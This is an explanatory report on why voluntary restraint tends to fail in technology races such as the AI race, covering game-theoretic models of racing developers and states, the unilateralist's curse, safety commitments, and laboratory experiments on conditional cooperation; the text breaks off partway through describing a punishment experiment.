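# Voluntary restraint in technology races, and rules designed for fallible people

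## The claim, three explanations for it, and the games that describe a race

In a technology race, several actors, such as states, companies or single laboratories, each gain by developing a technology first and can move faster by taking less care. The United States and the Soviet Union ran such a race over nuclear weapons, and the companies building artificial intelligence (AI) are running one now. People in these races often promise to hold back, for example by leaving a weapon unbuilt, postponing an experiment, or pausing the training of a more capable AI model until they understand the last one. This restraint is voluntary if no outside party can compel it, whereas a binding constraint is a rule that an outside party can check and enforce.

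A common claim about such promises has two parts. The first is that voluntary restraint tends to fail in races, because holding back may just let someone else win. The second is that rules should be designed to work with fallible people, who may be selfish, biased, mistaken or under pressure without being wicked. David Hume's maxim that one should design institutions as if everyone in them were a knave is an old version of this second part. One can accept the first part and still doubt the second, for instance because the people who write the rules are fallible too.

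The words "tends to" matter here because restraint is not rare. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) lists valuable technologies that people have slowed or mostly left alone out of caution, including nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering and human cloning. But the list mixes voluntary restraint with binding restraint, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's ban on human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

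### Motives, judgement and situation

One explanation for why a promise to hold back would fail is that people want wealth, power and glory more than they want to keep their word. The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr traced political evil to human nature in this way, and readers often take the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes to have done the same. If motives are the problem, the remedy is to put better people in charge, or to divide power and punish abuse so that bad people can do less harm.

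Another explanation is poor judgement. The people in the race may mean well but get the danger wrong, through honest error or the common bias that makes one's own project look safer than a competitor's. Penalties do little about this, because someone who sincerely believes an experiment is safe does not expect to be fined. Better information, outside review and more time help more.

The remaining explanation is the situation, and its best-known statement is in *Man, the State, and War* by the political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1959). States have no common authority above them. Each judges its own grievances and any of them may use force at any time, so all must stay ready to meet force or suffer for their weakness. Even a state that wants peace may have to consider striking first, for fear that a rival will strike later from a better position. In a 2001 preface, Waltz repeated that balances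 of power come from the condition states are in, not from anyone's malevolence. If this is right, replacing the leaders will change little, and the remedy is to change what each side gains by racing or what each can know about the other.

Waltz divided the explanations differently, sorting theories of war by whether they find the main cause in human beings, in the internal make-up of states or in the system of states. He put selfishness and stupidity together under human beings, but for technology races it is more useful to separate the two, because their remedies differ so much. Hobbes is also harder to classify than his reputation suggests, because Waltz names him among the writers who made the argument from situation explicit, and Hobbes's own remedy, a sovereign, is a change of situation.

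In Waltz's medical comparison, a patient with infected tonsils gains little from a skilful appendectomy. He added that both organs may be infected, and that taking out only one may kill the patient.

### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, makes the argument from situation precise. Its most famous example is the prisoner's dilemma. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes a version in which the police have captured two partners in crime. Each can stay silent or betray the other in the hope of going free. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both betray each other.

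An arms race can have the same structure. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, uses a simple case in which a weapon costs 1 to build and, if only one side has it, that side takes 2 from the other. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A gets 1 by building and 0 by not building. If B builds, A gets −1 by building and −2 by not building. A therefore does better by building whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So even if neither side is wicked or confused, both build and get −1, when they could have had 0 by holding back. Joint building is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone.

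The stag hunt goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, and Waltz builds much of his case on it. Five hungry men agree to trap a stag, which would feed them all. A hare comes within reach of one man, who grabs it, and the stag escapes. He might have reasoned that cooperation serves him better in the long run, but he also has reason to think that if he lets the hare go, the next man may leave his post for it. Waltz writes that the difficulty is "not only in the actors but also in the situations ...".

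In the modern version of the game, a share of the stag is worth more than a hare. With two hunters, and with illustrative values of 3 for a share and 1 for a hare, the payoffs are these:

| | B stays with the stag | B takes a hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays with the stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **A takes a hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A wants to do whatever B does. There are two stable outcomes, and both hunters prefer the one with the stag, but doubt about whether the other will stay keeps them from it. On these numbers, A should stay at his post if he thinks B is more than one-third likely to stay. If the trap needs five hunters, the chance that the other four all stay must exceed one-third, so A has to think each of them is about 76% likely to stay (if their choices are independent).

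### An example with extinction in it

Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, uses an example to show which game might describe a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly every cognitive task. Suppose a country thinks the chance of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

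Carlsmith doesn't assign values to the outcomes, but they are easy to add. Let extinction be worth 0 to the country and a world order it leads be worth 1. These two numbers only set the scale. Let *m* be the value of a shared order and *r* the value of an order led by the rival. If *m* is 0.6, the country values a certain shared order the same as a gamble with a 60% chance of leading the order and a 40% chance of extinction.

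If the rival is going slow, rushing gives the country 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and going slow gives it 0.9 × *m*. Going slow is better when *m* exceeds 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

If the rival is rushing instead, going slow lets it get there first and is worth 0.4*r*, which is at most 0.4 unless the country prefers the rival's order to its own. If the country rushes and wins, it gets 0.5. Even if rushing gives it only an even chance of winning, rushing is worth 0.25 + 0.2*r*, which is still more than 0.4*r*, so the country should rush too.

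Carlsmith places the shared order somewhere between the other two in value. With *r* at 0.2 and *m* halfway between that and 1, at 0.6, the country's own payoffs are:

| | Rival goes slow | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Country goes slow** | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| **Country rushes** | 0.50 | 0.29 |

This is a stag hunt, provided the rival sees things the same way. Neither country wants to speed up if both are going slow, or to slow down if both are rushing. Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects of the other. With these numbers, the country should go slow only if it is at least 84% confident that the rival will too. If *m* is raised to 0.8, 49% is enough. Carlsmith argues that these expectations can be self-fulfilling. If a country announces that it will defect because its opponents obviously will, it gives them a reason to defect.

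He also warns that the situation can be worse than either game, and the same table shows how. Suppose the country estimates the risk from its own project at 45% when it is really 50%. Rushing against a slow rival then looks worth 0.55, which beats 0.54, so the country will rush whatever the rival does. A five-point error has turned a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, at least from one side. (So small an error is enough because *m* is close to 0.56. If *m* were 0.8, the error would have to be at least 22 points.) Now suppose the country sees no extinction risk at all. Joint slowness and joint rushing both come out at 0.6, so any wish to have the technology sooner makes joint rushing look better. The country would then refuse to sign an enforceable treaty, which both sides in a prisoner's dilemma would welcome. Its rival then has a reason to rush too, even if it understands the danger.

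The example probably already contains a mistake. If the rival holds the same beliefs with the roles reversed, each side thinks its own project is safer, and they cannot both be right.

### Grace's objection to the arms race picture

Grace had made the case against treating AI as an arms race in 2022, with three small games. In the arms race, building costs one unit and a side that builds alone takes the other's ten. In what she calls the suicide race, any building at all destroys everything, so that everyone loses ten. The "safety-or-suicide race" lies halfway between them, with a 50% chance of destruction if anyone builds and the ordinary arms race payoffs otherwise. One player's payoffs are:

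| | Arms race | Suicide race | Safety-or-suicide race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This player alone builds | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| The other alone builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

The left-hand game is a prisoner's dilemma. In the middle game, nobody should ever build, even if a rival does. The right-hand game is a stag hunt. If only the chance of destruction varies, building is always the better choice below 45% and never above 90%. In between, each player wants to match the other. Grace acknowledges that she made up the parameters, which surely understate the harm of extinction by setting it at ten times the cost of a research programme. She claims only that nobody should assume an arms race without checking.

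*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* expresses this as a formula. Let *W* be the value of winning safely, *D* the harm from a catastrophe, and *p* the chance that whoever builds causes the catastrophe. Building when a rival has paused is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, while a joint pause is worth zero. Once *p* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), building is worth less than the joint pause and the game becomes a stag hunt. This threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, 1% if it is 99 times as bad, and 50% if the two are equal.

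The essay points out that this formula does not include how bad it would be to lose the race. That is true but a little misleading. If the rival has paused, there is nobody to lose to, so the harm of losing cannot affect whether a joint pause is stable. But the worse it is to come second, the more confident a sensible government will want to be that its rival really has paused before it stops too. This seems to be what worries most advocates of racing.

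Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people can behave as if they were in a race without having the incentives of one, so the fact that companies and governments are racing does not count against her view. She pictures cities dragging wooden horses through their own gates, each trying to get its horse in before its enemies do, without knowing whether treasure or soldiers are inside. A city does not have enough reason to pull its horse in just because the other cities are doing so.

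This also means that one cannot tell which explanation is right just by seeing people race, because ambition, a mistake about the horse, and a real prisoner's dilemma would all produce a race. To tell them apart, one has to see what happens when new leaders face the same rivals, when the same leaders get better evidence, or when the same people are put under a new rule. In the suicide race, better evidence might be enough to end the race. Grace compares it to eating sand, which the whole world avoids without a treaty because people understand that it is not in their interest.

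### The trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies this reasoning to the United States and China. It examines what follows from the assumptions of those who want America to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

If the advantage is decisive, a rival will see the project as a threat to its existence and may attack the project before it is finished. Losing control of a system able to overpower the great powers' armed forces would also be catastrophic, and control is hardest when ability leaps suddenly, as a decisive advantage requires. Finally, whoever commands such a system could overpower their own country's institutions, which would defeat the purpose if the country was racing to protect democracy. So each state should prefer that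 nobody builds such a system, and should build one only if it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, which is another name for a stag hunt.

They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each for joint restraint, 1 each for a joint race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is more than one-ninth (11%) confident that the other will. They therefore think that verification, the means for others to check whether a promise is being kept, could work even if it were far from perfect.

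But the 11% depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for holding back alone. Katzke and Futerman assume that a state that does so ends up at its rival's mercy, which they treat as a worst case on a par with extinction. That outcome may therefore be more than one point worse than a joint race. If its payoff is −20 instead of 0, the required confidence rises to 72%. The game is still a trust dilemma, but a much harder one. Katzke and Futerman also describe a United States that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build if it does not. If the United States cares only about its survival, it will build. The same reasoning that supports restraint when states trust each other therefore supports racing when they do not.

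Other modellers start with a prisoner's dilemma. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Lisa Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) have two countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster, less careful one. They find that countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first is larger than the perceived risk, and that cooperation becomes more stable when the risk looks larger. These findings disagree with those of the other models less than the titles suggest. One important difference is that their basic model assumes exactly one country will develop the technology, which rules out the possibility that nobody builds it. Philip Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also starts with a prisoner's dilemma and finds that adding existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

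Edward Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, fit both games into one model. Two states either pause or race, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The harm from the catastrophe is *C*, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. For equally capable states, with a winner-takes-all prize and little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give a forced race when *C* is below about 1.6 and the trust dilemma when *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9. Above that, each state does best to pause even if the other races.

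Their more worrying case is an unequal race, in which one state has an 88% chance of winning if both behave alike, and *C* is 2. The leader should pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard should race whatever the leader does, because the leader's caution is its only opening. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion. Trust would not help, since the laggard does not want to match the leader's restraint.

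### Unilateral, conditional and enforced restraint

How much a promise is worth depends on which of these games the parties are in.

A unilateral commitment is a promise to hold back regardless of what rivals do. Carlsmith describes two forms. An actor with a head start can "burn" it by using the time for safety work, but it has only as much time as its lead provides. Or it can drop out, though the actors who stay in will go on creating the danger. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a side that holds back alone loses 2. In the suicide race, it loses only what it would have lost anyway from the other side's racing. Holding back may do some good even against a rival who never slows down. Grace gives a model in which the opponent does no safety work, half of one's own safety work carries over to the opponent's system, and the best selfish policy is still to go as slowly as possible.

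A conditional commitment is a promise to hold back if a stated condition is met, such as rivals doing the same. In a stag hunt, this promise can be enough to secure mutual restraint, because neither player gains by cheating once each believes the other. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, it does very little, because B knows that if it holds back, A gains 1 by breaking its word.

The outcome then depends on whether anyone can see that the condition holds. Verification changes what the parties believe without changing their payoffs. Katzke and Futerman, drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, note that inspection open enough to prove compliance may expose secrets that a state needs for its security. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about verification for superintelligence, because a project would need enormous data centres that satellites and other national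 means of monitoring could spot. They concede that this would get harder if developers could train across many scattered sites, or with much less computing power.

Enforced restraint changes the payoffs. In the weapons table, a penalty of more than 1 for building makes holding back the better choice for each side, whatever the other does. A government can impose such a penalty within its own country, which is why Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation. No institution has equivalent power over countries, and he worries about what else one strong enough to have it might do.

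Katzke and Futerman think a treaty on superintelligence would need little enforcement, since rational states that understood the danger would have no reason to cheat. Their conclusion depends on both governments being rational and well informed, and staying that way through changes of leader and moments of panic. An enforced rule is better suited to fallible people because it can restrain developers without their agreement, whether they are greedy, frightened of a rival, or honestly mistaken about the risk. It does require somebody else to have judged the risk better.

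## Formal models of races between rational teams and between mistaken ones

In most of the games so far, each side chose between racing and holding back. Developers also choose how much care to take, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of that choice. In the model, teams take shortcuts even though they know exactly how dangerous their own shortcuts are.

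### How much care a leader can afford

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability somewhere between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability *s*, its own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

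Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams can see each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s* and the runner-up lets it win, the runner-up expects a payoff of *s*(1 − *e*). To win instead, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just under *s* − *d*, which is then also its chance of success. The runner-up does better by undercutting if *s* − *d* is more than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *d*/*e*, the highest safety level at which nobody wants to undercut it, or complete safety if *d*/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and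 colleagues give this formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The runner-up gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by letting the leader win, and could get no more than 0.2 by undercutting the leader on safety. If enmity is 1, the runner-up gets nothing from the leader's success and will take any gamble that might win. The leader then lowers its safety level to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

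These teams never misjudge each other, but the first example changes if the leader does. If it overestimates its rival and thinks its lead is only 0.1, it will choose a safety level of 0.2 and raise the chance of disaster for everyone from 60% to 80%. If it underestimates its rival and thinks its lead is 0.3, it will choose 0.6, and the runner-up will undercut it with a safety level just below 0.4. This second mistake mainly hurts the leader, which loses the race, while the chance of disaster stays at about 60%.

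### More teams

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know any team's capability, even their own. This table gives the chance of disaster in each case when *μ* is 1, calculated from their formulas.

| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
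| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams increase the danger in every row. When capabilities are public, extra teams narrow the gap between the top two. The average lead is *μ*/(*n* + 1), so going from two teams to five cuts it in half. When no team knows any team's capability, even its own, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team's shortcuts can cause a disaster only if it wins, so it risks less by taking them when there are more teams.

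The exception is when teams know only their own capability and *μ* is large, so skill counts for much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At *μ* = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

In most later models, a race becomes more dangerous as the number of competitors grows. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off on average.

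In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Going slower gives safety research time to catch up but lowers the lab's odds of winning a commercial prize. In the main example, when two labs compete, they use 11% of their computing power for capability and the risk of catastrophe is 53%. With three labs, the share rises to 50% and the risk to 75%. With four, the share is 95% and the risk is 81%.

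Here an extra lab adds to the total hazard only if the labs speed up. If each lab instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, labs may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates.

### More information

Armstrong and colleagues' best-known result is that information is dangerous. In their model, teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. But if enmity and *μ* are both low, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own. In the table, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 run a 42% risk if they know both teams' capabilities and a 56% risk if each knows only its own. The claim in the abstract that the danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own is therefore too strong, as Armstrong and colleagues explain later in the paper.

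The result depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. Under that rule, two teams who discover that they are nearly level will give up almost all their safety for a tiny advantage. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect who wins. In their model, a lead of 0.2 might give a 55% chance of winning or an 88% chance, depending on how decisive small leads are. Public information still makes close rivals more reckless, but it also leads rivals who are far apart to take fewer risks. They find that the second effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so public information is usually safer than private information.

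Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier model, from Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a larger gap between rivals raises risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a larger lead never makes the winner less safe.

Each team in the 2013 model chooses its safety level once, so no team can react to a rival. When teams can react, information also lets each side catch the other cheating. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, on a scale where the firms' top speed is 1. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, the firms risk a disaster that would end both their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with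 its rival's.

The outcome depends on how dangerous an all-out race would be, which Fudenberg and Koh measure by the constant rate of disaster that would leave the race's value to the firms unchanged. If this rate is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), where *g* is the pace of safety research, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, the firms can hold each other to that pace, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two thresholds, either can happen, much as in a stag hunt. If *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Raising *g* to 0.9 lowers them to 0.1 and 0.2, so faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain.

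Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm hide its newest work for a fixed time, so a firm that breaks the truce builds up a lead before its rival can respond. In much of the middle range, restraint survives only if this delay is short enough, and how short depends on the danger. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the first set of growth rates above and a discount rate of 3, their formula allows a delay about seven times as long as with a hazard of 0.6. Secrecy therefore harms a truce most when the firms are only moderately afraid. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting an embedded evaluator, an outside examiner working inside the company, report on progress that is not yet public.

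This reverses the practical advice one might take from the 2013 paper. The two results are compatible, because news of a close race can frighten teams that have no agreement and also protect an existing agreement. The second effect seems more relevant to judging promises to hold back.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even people who care only about the common good can make predictable mistakes. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several actors who could each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each actor estimates the step's value, with a random error equally likely to raise or lower the estimate, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Because one actor is enough, whether the step is taken depends on the most optimistic estimate.

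If the step is harmful, and each of *N* actors has an independent chance *p* of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With five actors and a 10% chance each, this is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten actors it is 65%, and with twenty it is 88%.

The curse is worst for steps that are only mildly harmful. Suppose the actors' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value of the step is −1, each actor mistakes it for beneficial 16% of the time, and at least one of five will go ahead 58% of the time. If the true value is −2, the chance that at least one goes ahead falls to 11%.

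These figures assume that errors are independent, but real developers read the same papers and hire from the same places. Correlated errors weaken the curse. If all five actors always erred together, the chance that at least one goes ahead would be 10%. If they shared one judgement half the time and judged independently otherwise, it would be about 25%.

Correlation also makes a majority vote less effective. If five independent actors hold one, the group goes ahead only if at least three of them are wrong, and the chance of this is 0.9%. If they share one judgement half the time, the chance is 5.4%, and if they always do, the vote is no better than asking any one of them. A common bias is worse still. If optimism raises each actor's chance of error to 30%, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 83% even if their remaining errors are independent, and a majority vote fails 16% of the time.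 In an endnote to an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) treat this kind of optimism as a separate problem, since it can mislead even a lone actor.

Besides voting, Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors pool their evidence, defer to existing laws and institutions, or correct for the curse on their own by demanding stronger evidence when more people could act. If true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, one of two actors should go ahead only if the estimated value is above 0.54, and one of four only if it is above 1. An online reply, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, objects to treating the curse as a problem for every group of agents, because agents who know they are fallible will be more cautious. But such caution takes more self-knowledge than people in a race usually show, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt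 that humans can do the calculation.

The historical record is another difficulty. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a rule of conformity might not have made the past better, since people who defied their contemporaries often turned out to be right. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most others with access would presumably have voted against it. One critique goes much further in its title, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*. The objection is weaker for irreversible steps, because a society can recover from many bad publications but might not recover from one dangerous pathogen.

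The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If a treaty needs five states to ratify it, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, a good treaty fails 41% of the time. Requiring unanimous consent before anyone acts guards against rash developers, but requiring it before a rule takes effect protects them, because a single refusal can block the rule.

The most optimistic developer in a technology race also gives the others a reason to speed up. The others may speed up merely because they suspect that someone else will be foolish. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh, assumes that a firm that stops cannot start again. In this model, firms that doubt their rivals' rationality may race to ruin in every equilibrium. Slow monitoring does less damage than this distrust.

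### Commitments that a developer may refuse

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) show how penalising anyone who takes risks can go too far, even though it is the obvious rule if mistakes and competition both push towards recklessness. In their evolutionary model, players copy strategies that are earning more and occasionally try something new.

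Developers race in pairs for a large prize. Safe development has a small cost and moves at speed 1. Unsafe development avoids that cost and moves at speed *v*, which is 1.5 in the main examples, but it risks a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. Whoever finishes first takes the prize, and developers who finish together split it.

This example counts half the prize earned at the safe pace as 1 and leaves out the small income along the way. Two unsafe developers finish 1.5 times as fast, but with a 60% risk of disaster they keep their gains only 40% of the time, so each gets 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 on average. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize, so it averages 2 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 1.2.

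| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 1 | 0 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 1.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a penalty helps. But if the risk is only 20%, two unsafe developers get 1.2 each and two safe ones still get 1, so both are better off taking the risk. In general, unsafe development is better for the pair when the risk is below 1 − 1/*v*, or 33% at this speed. Above 1 − 1/(3*v*), or 78%, safe development spreads without help. Between 33% and 78%, developers drift towards unsafe development although they would be better off developing safely.

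Han and colleagues first let players punish all unsafe work by slowing the offender down. If a punisher can take a full unit of speed from an offender while losing only 0.3 itself, punishment also eliminates much of the risk-taking below the 33% line, which is the over-regulation the paper's title refers to. A regulator could avoid this by penalising risk only where it is too high, but when a technology is new, nobody knows how high the risk is.

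Their alternative is to let developers choose, before a race, whether to commit to working safely. The commitment binds only if both developers agree. A developer that refuses may take risks without penalty, but one that commits and then cheats faces punishment from its partner or an outside institution.

The most useful strategy in the dilemma zone is to commit, work safely if the other side also commits, punish cheats, and work unsafely against anyone who refuses to commit. At 60% risk, two developers using this strategy get 1 each. A developer who refuses to commit faces an unsafe opponent and gets 0.6, instead of the 1.2 available against a developer who always works safely. Refusing therefore yields less than committing, and the strategy spreads. In the low-risk zone, two developers who openly refuse get more than two who commit, so risk-taking survives there.

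Han and colleagues find that commitments reduce unsafe work in much of the dilemma zone without suppressing it in the low-risk zone. The improvement holds whether the pressure to copy successful players is weak or strong, and whether peers or outsiders do the punishing. But it depends on the penalty. If punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some players survive by promising safety and breaking their word.

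In this model, developers choose whether to join, but once they join, their promise is binding. If nobody could enforce the pledge, developers could cheat again.

The case against over-regulation also assumes that a disaster harms only the developer who took the risk, which fits ordinary products better than catastrophic ones. If a disaster also does outsiders harm equal to the whole prize, the level of risk below which unsafe work is better for everyone falls from 33% to about 17%. If that harm is ten times the prize, the level falls to 3%. The freedom to refuse then becomes a weakness, because one developer who opts out can harm all those who joined.

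Other models also find that a rule's design matters more than its strictness alone. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes one company that builds a general-purpose model and another that adapts it. A minimum safety standard below what the companies would have chosen anyway can lead the first company to cut its safety work, leaving the product less safe than it would be with no rule. A better-chosen standard can make the product safer and both companies richer, because each can rely on the other's effort.

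Gan finds that labs respond to a rule on safety effort alone by racing faster, which offsets part of the rule's benefit. Requiring every lab to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%. A common limit on speed lowers it to 6%.

If just one of the three labs slows to the speed that such a limit would set, its rivals also slow down, but by less, and the risk falls to 57%. A unilateral commitment achieves 27% of what the common rule would. This is useful, but less than the lab's one-third share of the race. With a smaller prize, the rivals may instead respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

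This is because labs under a common rule will accept a month's delay if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which makes up for getting the rewards later. A lab racing on its own requires a reduction of at least 8.3 points, because it counts only a third of the hazard it creates and loses ground to its rivals while it waits.

### From models to real developers

A model can show whether a conclusion follows from its premises. For example, a few lines of arithmetic on the unilateralist's curse show that good intentions and unbiased judgement are not enough to prevent harmful actions. But the arithmetic cannot establish whether a real laboratory's chance of error is 10% or 1%, or how closely its errors correlate with its competitors'.

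Gan's figures look precise but have the same limitation. The 75% risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of competition to make three labs race at the assumed speed, so the model cannot be evidence that competition is why real labs go so fast. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the delay needs to remove only 1.7 points of hazard a month for a racing lab to accept it. If the risk is below about 12%, no strength of competition reproduces the assumed race.

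Many models also build in the features that make races look hopeless. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that existing models largely assume a single winner, though several advanced AI systems may coexist. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), two identical players race while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate that neither can change. Armstrong and colleagues make the opposite simplification by assuming that a team can always achieve complete safety if it is willing to fall one point behind. Nobody knows whether complete safety is possible for superintelligence, however far behind a team is willing to fall.

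The most important omission from Gan's model, for this report, is a lab that keeps its word to its own disadvantage, out of conscience or concern for its reputation. Gan's labs care only about the value of their own business, and a pledge to slow down collapses because each lab would gain by speeding up again. The model shows how strong the temptation to break a pledge would be under those assumptions, but not how often people would give in to it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had participants play through such a race. Fear of falling behind helped to drive their unsafe choices, and so did the habits they formed in the first few rounds.

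## Laboratory experiments on promises, penalties and self-serving judgement

The labs in Gan's model break a pledge whenever they gain by doing so. For decades, economists and political scientists have paid volunteers to play games that test whether people behave this way. Each player in these games gains by giving less or taking more than the group would like.

### The public goods game

In a public goods game, players decide how much to give to a project that benefits the whole group. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) gave four players 20 tokens each. Players kept whatever they didn't give, and every player received 0.4 tokens for each token in the project, no matter who gave it.

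Suppose the four players give 4, 5, 6 and 8 tokens. The project holds 23 tokens and pays each player 9.2, so they finish with 25.2, 24.2, 23.2 and 21.2. The most generous player ends up with the least. The game is a four-player prisoner's dilemma, because each token given costs the giver 0.6 but makes the group as a whole 0.6 richer. Each player finishes with 32 if everyone gives everything and 20 if nobody gives anything. If one player gives nothing while the other three give everything, that player finishes with 44 and the others with 24 each.

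Fischbacher and colleagues asked 44 students in Zurich to state how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three players. The students played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation. Half the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more if the others gave more. 30% were free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 14% roughly matched the others' average up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more.

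Even the conditional cooperators tended to give less than the others. Only four of the 44 students matched the others exactly, and 12% of the conditional cooperators' answers were above what the others gave. Fischbacher and colleagues suggest that this tendency, together with the free riders, explains why giving declines when groups play repeatedly.

A made-up example shows how fast contributions can fall. Three players each give what the rest of the group gave on average in the previous round, and a fourth gives nothing. If the three start at 12 tokens each, they each give 8 in the second round, 5.3 in the third and 0.3 in the tenth. Contributions also fall without a free rider. If all four players start at 12 tokens and then give 10% less than the others gave on average in the previous round, each gives 4.6 in the tenth.

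This is a problem for conditional commitments. If several developers each promise to be as careful as their rivals, and each slightly overrates its own care, they could all believe they are keeping the promise while safety gets steadily worse.

### Letting the players punish each other

Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran the same game with 112 students in groups of four. Each student played ten rounds with punishment allowed and ten without. In the punishment rounds, players saw what everyone had given and could then assign points to each other. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. Assigning one point to a player cost the punisher one token, and the total cost rose to 30 tokens for ten points.

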